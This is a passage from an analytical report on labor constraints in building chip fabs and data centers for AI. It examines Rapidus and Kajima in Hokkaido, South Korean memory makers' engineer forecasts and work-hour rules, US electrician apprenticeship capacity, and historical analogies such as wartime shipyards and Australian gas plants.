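Construction in snowy parts of Hokkaido usually stops for the winter, but Kajima covered much of its site there with tents, heated the ground and did not lose a day, according to Mochizuki and Furukawa (2024), in *Japan’s chip companies are fighting with ski resorts for construction workers*. It kept people on site around the clock, though nights and weekends cost at least 25% more, and paid 10 to 15% extra for newer cranes. The crane supplier said Kajima made clear that the schedule came before cost. Kajima also arranged shuttle buses after the traffic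 jams in Kumamoto.

Kajima expected 2,000 workers at the peak of construction and 4,000 at the peak of equipment installation, according to Construct Hokkaido, a regional building news site. It later planned for as many as 4,500. Installation can thus need twice as many workers as construction, and it is the stage when specialized skills matter most.

Rapidus's pilot line started in April 2025, as planned, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Meeting that date is strong evidence that Japan can still build quickly, since much of the work took place under the overtime cap, in a remote region and through a hard winter. But a pilot line is much smaller than a full production line.

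Rapidus has since postponed its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, while its standard chips remain due in the second half of fiscal 2027. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company executive told Nikkei the design kit customers need to plan their chips is taking longer because they keep asking for more performance. Demand is also uncertain, as Rapidus still had no customer committed to buying in volume in July, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

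Hiring more chip engineers with experience might help finish a design kit, but hiring more electricians would not. When Rapidus broke ground, The Japan Times (2023) reported doubts about whether it could recruit enough of these engineers. No Japanese company had made chips nearly as advanced as the ones Rapidus planned. Rapidus hired veterans of Japan's older chipmakers and sent researchers to Albany, New York, to develop the process with IBM (Evertiq, *Rapidus breaks ground on semiconductor plant in Hokkaido*, 2023). It expected to need only 500 to 600 engineers for mass production, so it was looking for rare experience more than large numbers.

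### Data centers around Tokyo and Osaka

About 90% of Japan's data centers are in the Tokyo and Osaka areas (Adnkronos, *Data Center Construction Causing Friction with Locals in Japan*, 2026). A survey by the trade publication Nikkei xTECH found 24 companies planning 38 new or expanded centers, some of them outside those areas (PR Times, *Data Center Construction Boom to Continue in Japan Beyond 2026*, 2026).

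If all 38 projects peaked at the same time and each needed 750 workers, as in YazdanPanah's example of a 64 MW building, they would employ 28,500 people. That is about 1% of Japan's skilled construction workers, but the projects would need a much larger share of the electricians and pipefitters near Tokyo and Osaka.

Construction prices suggest that contractors in Japan are hard to get. In 2023, Turner & Townsend ranked Tokyo the most expensive place in the world to build a data center, up from fourth a year earlier, and attributed the rise to growing demand and limited contractor capacity. But Tokyo's ten-year wait for grid power is several times longer than a data center takes to build, so a lack of builders would mainly delay projects that already have a grid connection.

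Labor shortages could still delay data centers indirectly by slowing work on the power grid. Skilled workers are especially hard to find for transmission lines and renewable energy, according to 千葉 (2026) in the business magazine 東洋経済, and restarting nuclear reactors also requires electricians.

### Chip staff and foreign workers

The industry association JEITA has estimated that Japan's main chipmakers will need about 40,000 more people over ten years. This is a hiring target from a group that wants the government to pay for training, not a count of vacancies. The target averages 4,000 people a year, equal to 4 to 5% of the roughly 90,000 people who earn a bachelor's degree in engineering in Japan each year. The two Kumamoto fabs will employ about 3,400 people between them.

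Construction companies increasingly rely on foreign workers. The labor ministry counted about 178,000 in the industry in October 2024, just under 4% of the workforce. Many are technical interns, who come for up to five years under a program that officially exists to pass on skills to poorer countries. Interns generally can't change employers, which has left some stuck with abusive ones. Others hold the Specified Skilled Worker visa, introduced in 2019, which requires skill and language tests and lets people move between employers in the same field.

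In April 2027, a program called Employment for Skill Development will replace the internships. Its stated purpose is to supply labor, and it trains people over three years to qualify for the skilled visa. Workers who pass certain tests will be able to change employers after one to two years. That should make it easier for a well-paid fab site to recruit them away from the small contractors who brought them to Japan.

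The new rules won't quickly produce electricians, because most wiring requires a Japanese license. Japan also has to compete for migrants. JAC, an organization that helps construction companies employ foreign workers, says the weak yen is one cause of the labor shortage because it reduces what workers can send home.

### The projects that wait

In Hokkaido, the retailer Yodobashi gave up on a luxury hotel in Sapporo while Kajima was building for Rapidus. The regional railway postponed its redevelopment plans, and developers in the ski resort of Niseko dropped new projects. Mochizuki and Furukawa attribute these decisions to the weak yen and expensive materials as well as labor shortages. Rapidus faced the same costs, but its backers were willing to pay them.

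Tokyo has similar cases without a fab nearby. The redevelopment of the Shibuya district is almost eight years behind schedule and should now finish in March 2035, according to The Star's *Why Japan's ambitious urban redevelopment projects are stalling* (2026). Kajima's president said that such projects are often delayed or suspended because clients' budgets don't match actual costs (Jiji Press' *Kajima Chief Seeks to Address Higher Costs with Clients* (2026)). As a contractor, he would rather see budgets rise than prices fall, but his account fits the theory that a shortage first stops the projects whose owners gain least from finishing them.

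The slowdown shows up in cement sales. The cement industry expects demand to fall to 30 million tons in fiscal 2026, less than in 1964, the year of the first Tokyo Olympics. Jiji Press' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026) attributes the decline partly to weaker demand for construction, and also to labor shortages and the overtime cap. Fabs and data centers can't have caused much of the slowdown, because the Kumamoto and Rapidus sites together needed about 11,500 workers at their peaks, or 0.24% of the construction workforce.

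Japan can keep moving ordinary workers to its priority projects for many years, but the people who know how to build fabs are harder to replace. Kajima led the construction of at least ten chip plants in the decade to 2024. Koichi Takano, who managed the Rapidus project, was 59 in 2024. His team had worked together for more than two decades, and most of its members were close to retirement.

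## Could a lack of engineers or builders hold back South Korea's memory chips?

A shortage of workers does not seem to have limited South Korea's output of memory chips in 2026. The main limit was clean-room space, because memory makers cut back construction when they were losing money in 2023. SK hynix has since had 20,000 people a day working on the construction of its largest site, and has moved the opening forward. A shortage of engineers is a more serious long-term worry, but the forecasts of its size are weak.

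Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. A shortage of HBM limits AI compute even if TSMC has processors to spare. The shortage in 2026 was severe. In June, SK hynix warned that speeding up construction would still not meet the demand it expected from AI (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

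### Fewer young people, but mostly later

South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. Births fell from about 640,000 in 2000 to 495,000 in 2003 and 272,000 in 2020. Official projections show the population aged 15 to 64 falling by more than half between 2022 and 2072.

As in Taiwan, most of this decline will take years to reach chipmakers. People born in 2003 are now finishing university. Births stayed above 400,000 a year from 2003 until 2016, so the steepest fall in the number of graduates should begin around 2040. The fabs now under construction will open well before that.

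### 54,000, 77,000 and 81,000

The most quoted forecast, made by the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022, before the AI boom, is that the chip industry will be short of 54,000 workers by 2031. The association expected the workforce to grow by 127,000, from 177,000 in 2021 to 304,000 in 2031, according to Moon, in *Government Announces Training of 150,000 Semiconductor Workers*. A shortage of 54,000 therefore implies that only 73,000 new workers would join. The association has also estimated the shortage at 30,000 to 50,000.

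The Diplomat's *The Global Battle for Chip Talent* (2024) notes that 54,000 is more than 30 times the shortage of 1,784 reported in 2022. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the first figure is a ten-year projection and the second is a count of missing workers. The 2022 shortage was only 1% of the workforce, even though the industry was already complaining of a talent crisis.

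South Korea's state auditors found serious errors in the government's version of the forecast, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't audit reveals potential 81,000 worker shortfall for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2025). The trade ministry had used the same figure of 127,000 new jobs and ignored the need to replace people who retire or leave. A new estimate made for the auditors put the need at 181,000 hires, with 92,000 for new jobs and 89,000 for replacements. The auditors also found that the education ministry's plan to supply 151,000 people included about 50,000 existing industry workers who would only be retrained. Without them, the shortfall could reach 81,000 workers.

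So the estimated shortage grew even though the auditors expected the industry to add fewer jobs. Their correction is reasonable, but the new estimate still compares planned training with expected hiring and doesn't appear to count people who move into chips from other industries. The American forecasts have the same weakness.

*Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Korea* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2025) gives a third figure, a shortage of 77,000 workers if supply stays at its current level. The report's English summary misprints this as 770,000, more than four times the number of people in the industry.

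All these forecasts may also be too low for memory. Growth from 177,000 to 304,000 is 5.6% a year, or 31% over five years, but SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won now wants to double production capacity within five years, according to 권 (2026), in *[르포] "3년 걸릴 줄 알았는데 벌써 여기까지"…600조 쏟아붓는 SK하이닉스 용인*. New fabs need fewer people per wafer than old ones, but SK hynix will probably have to hire faster than planners expected in 2022.

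### The 52-hour week

South Korean law limits the working week to 52 hours, including 12 hours of overtime. Chip companies want an exemption for research and development staff, and their industry association asked parliament for one in February 2025. They argue that development work surges when a customer needs a new chip quickly, and that foreign rivals face looser rules. Unions say the exemption would lower pay and make long hours permanent.

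The best evidence in the dispute favors the unions. Companies can already get permission for longer weeks in chip research. Since March 2025, they have been able to ask for six months at a time, with up to 64 hours a week in the first three months and 60 in the next three. The Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026) reports that the industry applied for extensions 62 times in a year and a half, and only four of those applications were for six months. Samsung made 22 of the 62 applications and SK hynix made five. Researchers with permission to work longer averaged 49.9 hours a week at Samsung and 46.3 at SK hynix, both within the ordinary limit.

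The figures come from the labor ministry and the companies through Lee Yongwoo, a lawmaker who opposes loosening the rules. They don't rule out the companies' argument, because an average can hide a few 70-hour weeks before a deadline, and managers may avoid extensions because they require employees' consent and official approval. But SK hynix took the lead in HBM while hardly using the extensions, so the limit on hours is a poor explanation for why Samsung fell behind.

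Parliament passed the chip law on January 29, 2026, by 199 votes to 0 with 7 abstentions. The law provides financial support, faster permits, and power, water and roads for chip clusters. It leaves out the exemption because the ruling Democratic Party opposed it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Semiconductor Special Act" Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*.

The party has since wavered. On October 20, it introduced a bill for special industrial zones that would exempt highly paid staff and researchers from the 52-hour week, and planned to introduce a version without the exemption the next day (NewsTomato's *노동계 반발에 '주52시간' 두 갈래 입법…사실상 '특례 적용' 가닥* (2026)). Unions demanded that it withdraw the first bill. Six business groups objected to the second. They promised to negotiate fair pay and protect workers' health if the exemption passed (박's *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"* (2026)).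 President Lee Jae-myung said any exemption must include premium pay for the extra hours. The government, employers and unions agreed on an agenda for talks in early November, with no date for a vote.

Even if the exemption passes, it may not cover most memory engineers. The zones are for regions outside the capital area, such as a planned chip cluster in the southwest, while Yongin and Pyeongtaek are both close to Seoul. Longer laboratory hours could bring a new generation of HBM sooner, but they wouldn't add factory space.

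### Medicine, rivals and bonuses

Many of South Korea's best science students choose medicine over engineering. Samsung and SK hynix pay for degree programs at leading universities that guarantee graduates a job, but many applicants who are offered a place decline it. In the main admissions round for 2024, the number who declined equaled 130% of the places in Korea University's program with SK hynix and 70% of those in Yonsei University's program with Samsung, according to *Chip industry faces bleak future as young talent turns to medicine* (김, 2024).

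A rate above 100% is possible because the university offers each declined place to the next applicant, who may also decline, so the programs may still fill their places. In the early round, Korea University had 13.5 applicants per place and Sungkyunkwan University, another of Samsung's partners, had 32.1. The programs have about 500 places a year in total, while the industry association forecasts a need for 12,700 new workers a year.

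Graduate enrollment is better evidence of a shortage of people with advanced degrees. In 2023, 16 of Seoul National University's 28 master's programs in science and engineering failed to fill their places. Chip companies need these graduates to design new memory and solve production problems, and raising pay today won't produce more of them for several years.

Foreign companies also recruit South Korean engineers. DIGITIMES's *South Korea's semiconductor sector struggles amid severe talent shortage* blames American and Chinese companies in particular. Losing experienced engineers hurts South Korea, but those who join Micron may still help make HBM, so the effect on the world's AI compute is smaller.

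Engineers who move between Samsung and SK hynix don't change the national supply, but they can hurt the company they leave. In September 2025, SK hynix agreed with its union to put 10% of operating profit into bonuses and to remove the cap on individual payouts. Its operating profit for the year was about 47 trillion won, so the bonus pool came to roughly 140 million won (about $100,000) per employee. Samsung still capped its main bonus at half of annual salary, and its unions demanded a similar deal. Bonuses as large as SK hynix's give engineers a strong reason to change employers. They also give South Korean students a new reason to reconsider studying medicine, if they believe the boom will last.

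Disputes over pay could interrupt production sooner than a shortage of graduates would. Samsung's largest union at the time held the company's first strike in July 2024. The union said about 6,500 workers took part, and Samsung said production was not disrupted. Fabs are highly automated, so they can run for a while with fewer people, but a longer strike by maintenance staff would be more likely to reduce output.

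### Twenty thousand people in Yongin

SK hynix is building four fabs in Yongin, south of Seoul, at a long-term cost of about 600 trillion won (roughly $420 billion). About 20,000 people work there each day. 이데일리's *[르포]"2만명이 24시간 속도전"…2월 개장 앞둔 SK하이닉스 Y1* (2026) describes three shifts working around the clock. 이 (2026), in *[르포]SK하이닉스 용인 팹 속 '트리니티팹'…소부장 '데스밸리' 함께 넘는다*, reports that work continues seven days a week. The first fab is as large as six of the company's M15X fabs in Cheongju.

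The crew comes from all over the country, and housing is tight. Monthly rent for a one-room apartment nearby has risen from 700,000 or 800,000 won to as much as 2 million, according to 김 (2026), in *[르포] “여의도 1.4배가 거대 공사판”…‘단군 이래 최대’ 600조 투입으로 신규 팹 속도전*. At the average construction wage of around 280,000 won a day, someone who works 25 days a month earns 7 million won, so the increase would take nearly a fifth of their pay. To attract people, employers have to either cover the increase or pay more than usual.

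South Korea's chipmakers can afford to pay builders more. Paying 20,000 workers an extra 280,000 won each, every day for a year, would cost about 2 trillion won, or 4% of SK hynix's 2025 operating profit. Workers are also available. South Korea has around two million construction workers, and the industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in 2025 as other construction slumped. The Yongin project needs only about 1% of the country's construction workers, but a much larger share of its cleanroom pipefitters and electricians.

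The schedules show little sign of a labor shortage.

| Project | Earlier plan or setback | Latest date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongin, first clean room | May 2027 | February 2027 | Memory shortage |
| Yongin, all four fabs | Built in stages until 2045 | First clean room of the fourth fab by 2033 | Memory shortage |
| Cheongju, M15X | Work paused in 2023 | Clean room opened in October 2025 | Weak demand, then HBM orders |
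| Pyeongtaek, Samsung's P5 | Work paused in early 2024 | Operation in 2028 | Weak demand, then AI orders |

SK hynix plans to finish only the first clean room of its fourth Yongin fab by 2033, and it will add the other clean rooms and machines as demand requires, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 첫 팹에 소부장 실증시설…'트리니티팹' 가보니 [르포]*. Reports that it will "complete" Yongin 12 years early therefore overstate the change. Still, in August its board approved 35.2 trillion won for the second phase of the Yongin fab and 19.1 trillion for M17, another fab in Cheongju (Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026)).

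Yongin's longest delay came before construction began. SK hynix chose the site in 2019 and hoped to start building its first fab in 2022, but land purchases, permits and a dispute with a neighboring city over water delayed the start by about three years, to February 2025. The first clean room should open 24 months after that. A huge crew working day and night has shortened the work by three months.

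Samsung may repeat this experience at its own Yongin site, where it plans six fabs. Land preparation was due to begin in October 2026 amid disputes over compensation (Ko, 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*). The government wants new fabs to open at least two years early and plans to achieve this by speeding up approvals and infrastructure (Wang, 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*). It evidently doesn't see recruiting builders as the main problem.

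An accident could stop a site more abruptly than a shortage of workers. The average South Korean construction worker is over 50, and roughly one in seven is foreign, so crews on a rushed night shift may include older workers and people who don't share a language. The labor ministry can halt work after a death. In 2025, the builder POSCO E&C suspended work at all of its sites, more than 100 in total, after a series of fatal accidents. A similar suspension at Yongin could quickly use up the three months SK hynix has gained.

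### What limited memory output

A lack of clean-room space best explains the 2026 memory shortage, because memory makers need that space to install more machines. The space available in 2026 depended on decisions from 2023 and 2024, when Samsung and SK hynix had paused construction for lack of demand. HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so a company that converts a production line to HBM makes less memory in total.

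More workers in 2026 could not have undone those decisions, though more engineers might have helped a little by raising the share of HBM stacks that work. Equipment may become the tighter limit from 2027, when several large clean rooms open and every memory maker wants machines at once. Power is a greater risk for the later Yongin fabs because South Korea takes so long to build transmission lines.

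South Korea could still run short of builders if the projects overlap. Four sites with crews as large as Yongin's would need 80,000 people, or 4% of the construction workforce, and all four would need the same specialists. Tool installers would probably be the hardest to find, since South Korean companies also need them for factories in the United States, as the raid in Georgia showed.

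## How fast can the supply of skilled workers grow?

The United States could add tens of thousands of people to its electrical crews by 2030, but this would add hardly any journeymen beyond those who would have qualified anyway, because someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 will finish in 2031 or 2032. Apprentices do paid work from the start, and at most about 5% of the country's electricians work on building data centers, so the delay is less of a constraint than it seems. The supply of experienced specialists is much harder to increase.

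### From applicant to journeyman

An applicant for an electrical apprenticeship needs a high school diploma or equivalent. Union programs also give an aptitude test in math and reading, and not everyone gets in on the first attempt. Union apprentices then work 10,000 hours over five years, and non-union apprentices work at least 8,000 over four, according to Quartz. *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* (2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of a mostly non-union contractors' association, gives the usual minimum for class time as 144 hours for every 2,000 hours on the job. Most states then require a license, which involves passing a test on electrical codes.

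Apprentices in the building trades typically earn 50 to 90% of a journeyman's wage, with pay rising as they learn, according to a Department of Labor research summary. The starting wage is a rough guide to how productive a beginner is. Suppose a new apprentice does half as much work as a journeyman, and a journeyman spends a fifth of the day supervising them. Together they do the work of 1.3 journeymen, so the apprentice adds to the crew's output long before getting a license.

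Many apprentices never finish. The research firm Mathematica found that about 45% of people in registered apprenticeships across all occupations completed them. The main union program for electricians does better, with 32% dropping out, according to *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024). MCAA, an association of mechanical contractors, reports that 54% of Illinois construction apprentices in joint union-employer programs finish. The study it cites, *The Apprenticeship Alternative*, puts the rate in employer-only programs 22 percentage points lower. Some dropouts keep working in the trade as helpers, so completion rates understate how much labor the programs supply.

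Rege and colleagues surveyed 2,011 union apprentices and 149 people who had quit, most of whom left in their first or second year. Low pay was the main reason they gave for leaving. Only 49% of those who quit had a supportive mentor on the job, compared with 76% of current apprentices. Both problems would be fairly cheap to fix, though the sample of people who quit is small and may not be typical.

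### An example to 2030

The number of qualified electricians changes according to a simple equation:

Next year's workers = this year's workers − leavers + apprentices who finish + migrants

Independent Electrical Contractors' *Economic Impact of Merit Shop Electrical Contractors* (2026) reports about 750,000 employed electricians and 135,000 electrical apprentices in 2025. Federal statistics normally count apprentices as members of the trade they are learning, so about 615,000 of the 750,000 would be electricians who are not apprentices. The number of new apprentices rose from 38,825 in 2022 to an estimated 49,150 in 2025.

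The example assumes that 45% of apprentices finish, taking four years, and that intake stays at 49,150 after 2025. It also assumes that 20,000 electricians retire each year, the figure commonly quoted in the industry, and that net migration of electricians is zero. In the second case, intake rises 50% from the start of 2027. CSIS thinks apprenticeships need to expand by at least that much by 2030.

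| | 2025 | 2030, current intake | 2030, intake up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified electricians | 615,000 | 618,000 | 618,000 |
| Apprentices | 135,000 | 148,000 | 222,000 |
| Total | 750,000 | 766,000 | 840,000 |

About 103,000 apprentices finish over the five years and 100,000 electricians retire, so the number of qualified electricians barely changes. Raising intake doesn't change that number by 2030, because apprentices who start in 2027 won't have finished. But it puts another 74,000 apprentices to work. If each does half as much as a journeyman, after allowing for supervision, together they do the work of 37,000 journeymen. That equals the high estimate of the number of electricians now building data centers. Most of the new apprentices would work on other projects, but they would free experienced electricians to move to data centers.

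The weakest number in the example is the 20,000 leavers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the figure at about 73,000 a year, but that includes people who change occupation, such as an electrician promoted to site supervisor who may still work on the same building. If 73,000 electricians left each year and only finished apprentices replaced them, the trade would have shrunk quickly. Instead, it grew by 1.4% a year from 2019 to 2025, so many people must enter or return to it without a registered apprenticeship. The example assumes that these people balance the electricians who leave for other jobs.

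The intake for 2025 is also uncertain. Independent Electrical Contractors extrapolated it from earlier years, but a note on the same page lists only 9,798 new apprentices recorded by late September. That low figure is probably due to a misprint or a reporting lag, but if intake really fell, the forecast is too high.

Two other sources suggest that the results are reasonable. Sherwood estimates that 38,000 to 43,000 of the 313,000 to 336,000 apprentices in all construction trades, or 12 to 13%, finished in fiscal 2025. The same share of electrical apprentices would be 16,000 to 17,000, close to the 17,500 who finish in the example's first year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 75,900 more electricians over ten years, or about 38,000 over five, so the example's increase of 16,000 at current intake is somewhat pessimistic.

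Helping apprentices finish would produce journeymen sooner than recruiting more beginners. If the 98,000 apprentices who started in 2025 and 2026 finished at the union program's rate of 68%, the country would have up to 23,000 more journeymen by the end of 2030. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of those apprentices have already quit.

### Plenty of applicants, fewer places

Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose more than 70% between 2022 and 2024, according to the research firm Validated Insights. The number of new electrical apprentices rose only 21% over the same period. Some people apply to several programs, but the gap suggests that there are more willing recruits than training places. Snow also reports that trade school enrollment among Generation Z rose 1,421% in eight years, but that figure is much less informative because most of the generation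 was too young to enroll eight years ago.

CSIS argues that the shortage of instructors is the tightest limit on training. An electrician with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, but teaching often pays $50,000 to $70,000. Instructors also have to know the equipment in modern data centers, and few current ones do. Training sites with high-voltage and liquid-cooling equipment often cost $5 million to $10 million each. TechEd Magazine describes similar needs for instructors and laboratories at colleges.

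Closing the pay gap for instructors would cost little. An instructor who teaches 1,000 hours a year in classes of 20 can cover the minimum class time for about 140 apprentices, so the 222,000 apprentices in the high case would need about 1,600 full-time instructors. Paying each an extra $50,000 would cost $80 million a year. Recruiting them would still take time and would take electricians off construction sites, but 1,600 people are about 0.3% of qualified electricians.

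The number of jobs for apprentices may limit training more than classroom capacity does. An apprentice spends about 93% of the required hours at work, so a program can't admit people unless contractors will employ them. CSIS doesn't estimate how many instructor positions are vacant or how many applicants programs turn away for lack of instructors, so its ranking of the limits is a judgment.

Rules also restrict some new programs. Sherwood complains that Nevada, Oregon and Washington can require a new program to show that it is needed or to match existing programs' wages. Her association competes with union programs and would gain from looser rules. Unions argue that the rules protect pay and the quality of training.

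The number of non-union construction apprentices rose more than 60% from 2020 to 2025, compared with about 20% for union apprentices, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*. The shift toward non-union programs could lower the average completion rate. *The hazards of training* found that apprentices in joint union-employer programs were more likely to finish than similar apprentices in programs run by employers alone.

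Only part of the union's growth adds to the supply of skilled workers. IBEW president Cooper (2026) announced in *Making History* that the union had added about 30,000 new members so far in 2026, after more than 24,000 in all of 2025. Some are new apprentices, but others were already electrical workers when they joined.

### What the technology companies are paying for

Meta has committed $115 million to a training program that includes four weeks of paid instruction and a guaranteed job at one of its data center sites. BlackRock, the investment company, has promised $100 million for the skilled trades. Google has pledged $10 million to the union electricians' training organization and $50 million to a fund that aims to train more than 300,000 workers. The $50 million comes to about $167 a person, which might cover an online course but not an apprenticeship.

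These pledges and OpenAI's $1.5 million for the building trades unions total about $277 million, assuming Google's two pledges don't overlap. By comparison, unions and their contractors spend more than $2.5 billion on training every year, according to NABTU (2026), the federation of building trades unions. OpenAI's contribution, spread over five years, is about 0.01% of that annual spending.

About 68% of construction apprentices are in union programs, so NABTU's figure implies that these programs spend roughly $11,000 per apprentice each year. This estimate is probably too high, because the money also pays for journeymen's courses and for training in Canada. At that rate, training the extra 74,000 apprentices in the example would cost about $800 million a year, and the companies' combined pledges would cover about four months of it.

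The companies could easily afford more, since the $800 million is about 0.1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects this year. They may be contributing so little because they don't expect a shortage of journeymen to cost them much, or because each hopes someone else will pay to train workers any company can hire.

### Faster routes

Higher pay can immediately increase the supply of experienced electricians by persuading some to delay retirement. If everyone due to retire in a given year stayed one year longer, the country would have 20,000 more electricians for that year, which is more than now finish apprenticeships annually. Only some would stay, since the work is hard on older bodies, but they would be the people whom sites find hardest to replace. Overtime also helps immediately. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reported that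 data centers have already brought union members a lot of it.

Higher wages can't quickly add new journeymen, but they can lead experienced workers to delay retirement, work longer hours or return to the trade. The Workforce Intelligence Lab overlooks these responses when it claims, in an analysis quoted by Quartz, that no wage increase can "meaningfully expand the supply of journeymen in the near term."

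Traveling crews go where companies need them most. Union electricians can register for work with a local branch in another state, and contractors pay daily allowances to attract them. This can staff a campus in a small city within weeks, but it takes workers away from other regions.

Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to move there by simplifying license transfers, The Texas Tribune reports. If the three states' share of the country's electricians matches their share of its population, they have about 25,000. If one in twenty moved, Texas would gain roughly 1,300 electricians, or 2% of its current number. An IBEW official in Austin told the newspaper that it was too early to see any effect.

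Electricians who move from homebuilding to data centers need new skills, such as running large metal conduit and working on higher-voltage systems. Learning these takes months instead of the years a beginner needs. Oilfield electricians should need less retraining. The housing slump makes recruiting from both groups more useful now than in an ordinary boom, because some of the people hired would otherwise have had little work.

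Short courses work best for tasks that a supervisor can separate from the rest of the work, such as laying fiber, mounting racks or pulling cable. Meta's earlier course for fiber installers attracted 35,000 applications in its first week, so recruits are easy to find. A four-week course won't teach someone to find a fault in a power system, and licensing rules limit what its graduates may do alone. But if newcomers pull the cable, journeymen can spend their time on the connections.

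None of these routes produces many commissioning engineers or superintendents. The quickest way to get more is to promote good journeymen and engineers early and accept some mistakes.

### Immigration

Immigrants make up about a quarter of American construction workers, but a much smaller share of electricians than of roofers or drywall installers. A foreign qualification rarely counts in full toward an electrician's license. CSIS proposes short bridging courses that would let trained foreigners qualify for an American license faster.

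Visa rules make it hard for the United States to bring in skilled tradespeople from abroad. The H-2B, the main temporary visa for manual work outside farming, is for seasonal or short-term jobs and has a basic limit of 66,000 a year across all industries. A permanent visa for a skilled tradesperson usually takes years. Taiwan and Japan have opened new routes for foreign construction workers, but the United States has not opened one for electricians.

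Recent immigration policy has reduced the supply of workers. Net immigration fell close to zero in 2025, or below zero by some estimates. In the AGC's survey that year, about 28% of construction companies said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, but only about 5% reported a visit from immigration agents. More often, workers had stayed away or subcontractors had lost people, so fear of raids probably affected more sites than raids did.

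Data center builders are less exposed to immigration enforcement than homebuilders because so much of their work is electrical. They still need concrete crews, roofers and laborers, and a late foundation delays the crews that follow. The economists Troup Howard, Mengqi Wang and Dayin Zhang found that an earlier expansion of enforcement reduced both homebuilding and the employment of US-born construction workers. Electricians have less work when there are fewer people to frame houses. Some of them could move to data centers, but many live far from one, and the country would be short of houses.

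### Training for a boom that may end

Workers and contractors have good reason to doubt that the boom will last. American construction employment fell from about 7.7 million in 2006 to 5.5 million by 2011, and many of those who left never came back. Rege and colleagues found that 41% of union apprentices joined without knowing that electrical work could be cyclical. A slump also delays training, because apprentices who are laid off can't build up work hours. *The hazards of training* found that apprenticeships take longer when unemployment is high.

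Data centers offer few permanent jobs to the people who build them. The Stargate campus in Abilene is required to employ only 57 people once construction ends, according to Quartz. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs projection that data center occupancy would peak in late 2026 and that demand would then slow. Construction spending has kept rising fast since then, but someone who starts training in 2027 has to guess how much work there will be in 2032.

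A contractor pays for an apprentice's mistakes in the first months and expects to earn the money back in later years, when the apprentice is skilled but still costs less than a journeyman. If work runs out or a data center hires the apprentice away, the contractor loses its investment. Contractors therefore train fewer people than the industry needs.

The risk to electricians, though, is smaller than it looks. Even if all data center construction stopped, at most about 37,000 electricians would need other work, fewer than half of the 81,000 openings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for a single year. Homes, factories and the grid would still need licensed electricians. The risk is greater in a town with one huge data center campus, or if an AI crash caused a general recession. Specialists in data center commissioning would also be more exposed.

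### Shipyards and gas plants

American shipyards in the Second World War are the best example of skilled work expanding quickly. They employed fewer than 200,000 people in mid-1940 and about 1.7 million by the end of 1943. Most of the newcomers had never built a ship. The yards divided the work into single tasks, such as one type of weld, which people could learn in weeks rather than the years it took to learn a whole craft. Experienced shipbuilders became supervisors and instructors.

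The early Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, took around eight months each to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and the hours of labor per ship had fallen by more than half. Practice helped, but the economist Peter Thompson found in the yards' records that new equipment explained much of the gain and that some of the speedup came at the expense of quality. Many of the ships later developed cracks, partly because of brittle steel and partly because of poor welding.

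The shipyards had advantages that AI companies lack. The government paid almost any price and stopped most nonessential construction in 1942, which freed builders for war work. The yards also built more than 2,700 ships to nearly the same design, so a worker who knew one task could repeat it for years. AI data centers are more alike than most large buildings, but their designs change with each generation of chips. A crew of novices could probably learn to install the same power module a thousand times, but they would be much less useful on a fab's ultrapure gas lines.

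Australia lacked those advantages during its gas export boom. Between 2009 and 2012, companies approved seven huge plants to liquefy natural gas, in a country of about 23 million people. Several were on remote coasts, and they competed with iron ore and coal mines for electricians, welders and pipefitters. Some tradespeople earned more than A$200,000 a year. Companies also brought in skilled foreigners on temporary visas.

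The largest of these projects, Chevron's Gorgon plant, had a budget of US$37 billion in 2009 and eventually cost about US$54 billion. It shipped its first gas in March 2016 instead of 2014, so it took roughly a quarter longer than planned. The Ichthys plant, due at the end of 2016, began exporting in October 2018. Chevron blamed high labor costs and low productivity, but also bad weather, difficult logistics and the strong Australian dollar. Gorgon's first big cost increase was 40% in US dollars but only about 20% in Australian dollars, so the exchange rate accounts for a good part of the overrun.

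Companies finished all seven plants despite these problems. If a shortage made a two-year data center project take a quarter longer, as at Gorgon, the data center would open six months late. But the United States is much better placed than Australia was, because Australian mining investment peaked at around 8% of GDP, while American spending on data center buildings is still below 0.3%. Conditions would be closer to Australia's in a few regions where data centers, fabs and power plants all need the same crews at once.

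## Can prefabrication, robots and AI replace the missing workers?

Before 2030, prefabrication will probably save more skilled labor on data center sites than robots or AI will. It moves much of the electrical and piping work into factories, where people with less training can do a lot of it, although final testing stays on site. Robots have so far mainly marked floors, drilled holes and dug earth. AI already speeds up design and could make beginners more productive. But the largest gains forecasters expect depend on AI that can do nearly all office work and, later, on huge numbers of robots.

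### Electrical rooms on trucks

In a conventional data center, electricians mount switchgear, batteries and distribution panels in an empty room and wire them together. Workers can instead build this room in a factory, as Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros explain in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (2026), a study for SemiAnalysis. Factory workers fix the equipment to a steel frame called a skid, wire it, and run it at full load. A skid with walls and a roof is called a module. A truck takes the module to the site, a crane sets it on its foundation, and electricians connect the cables going in and out.

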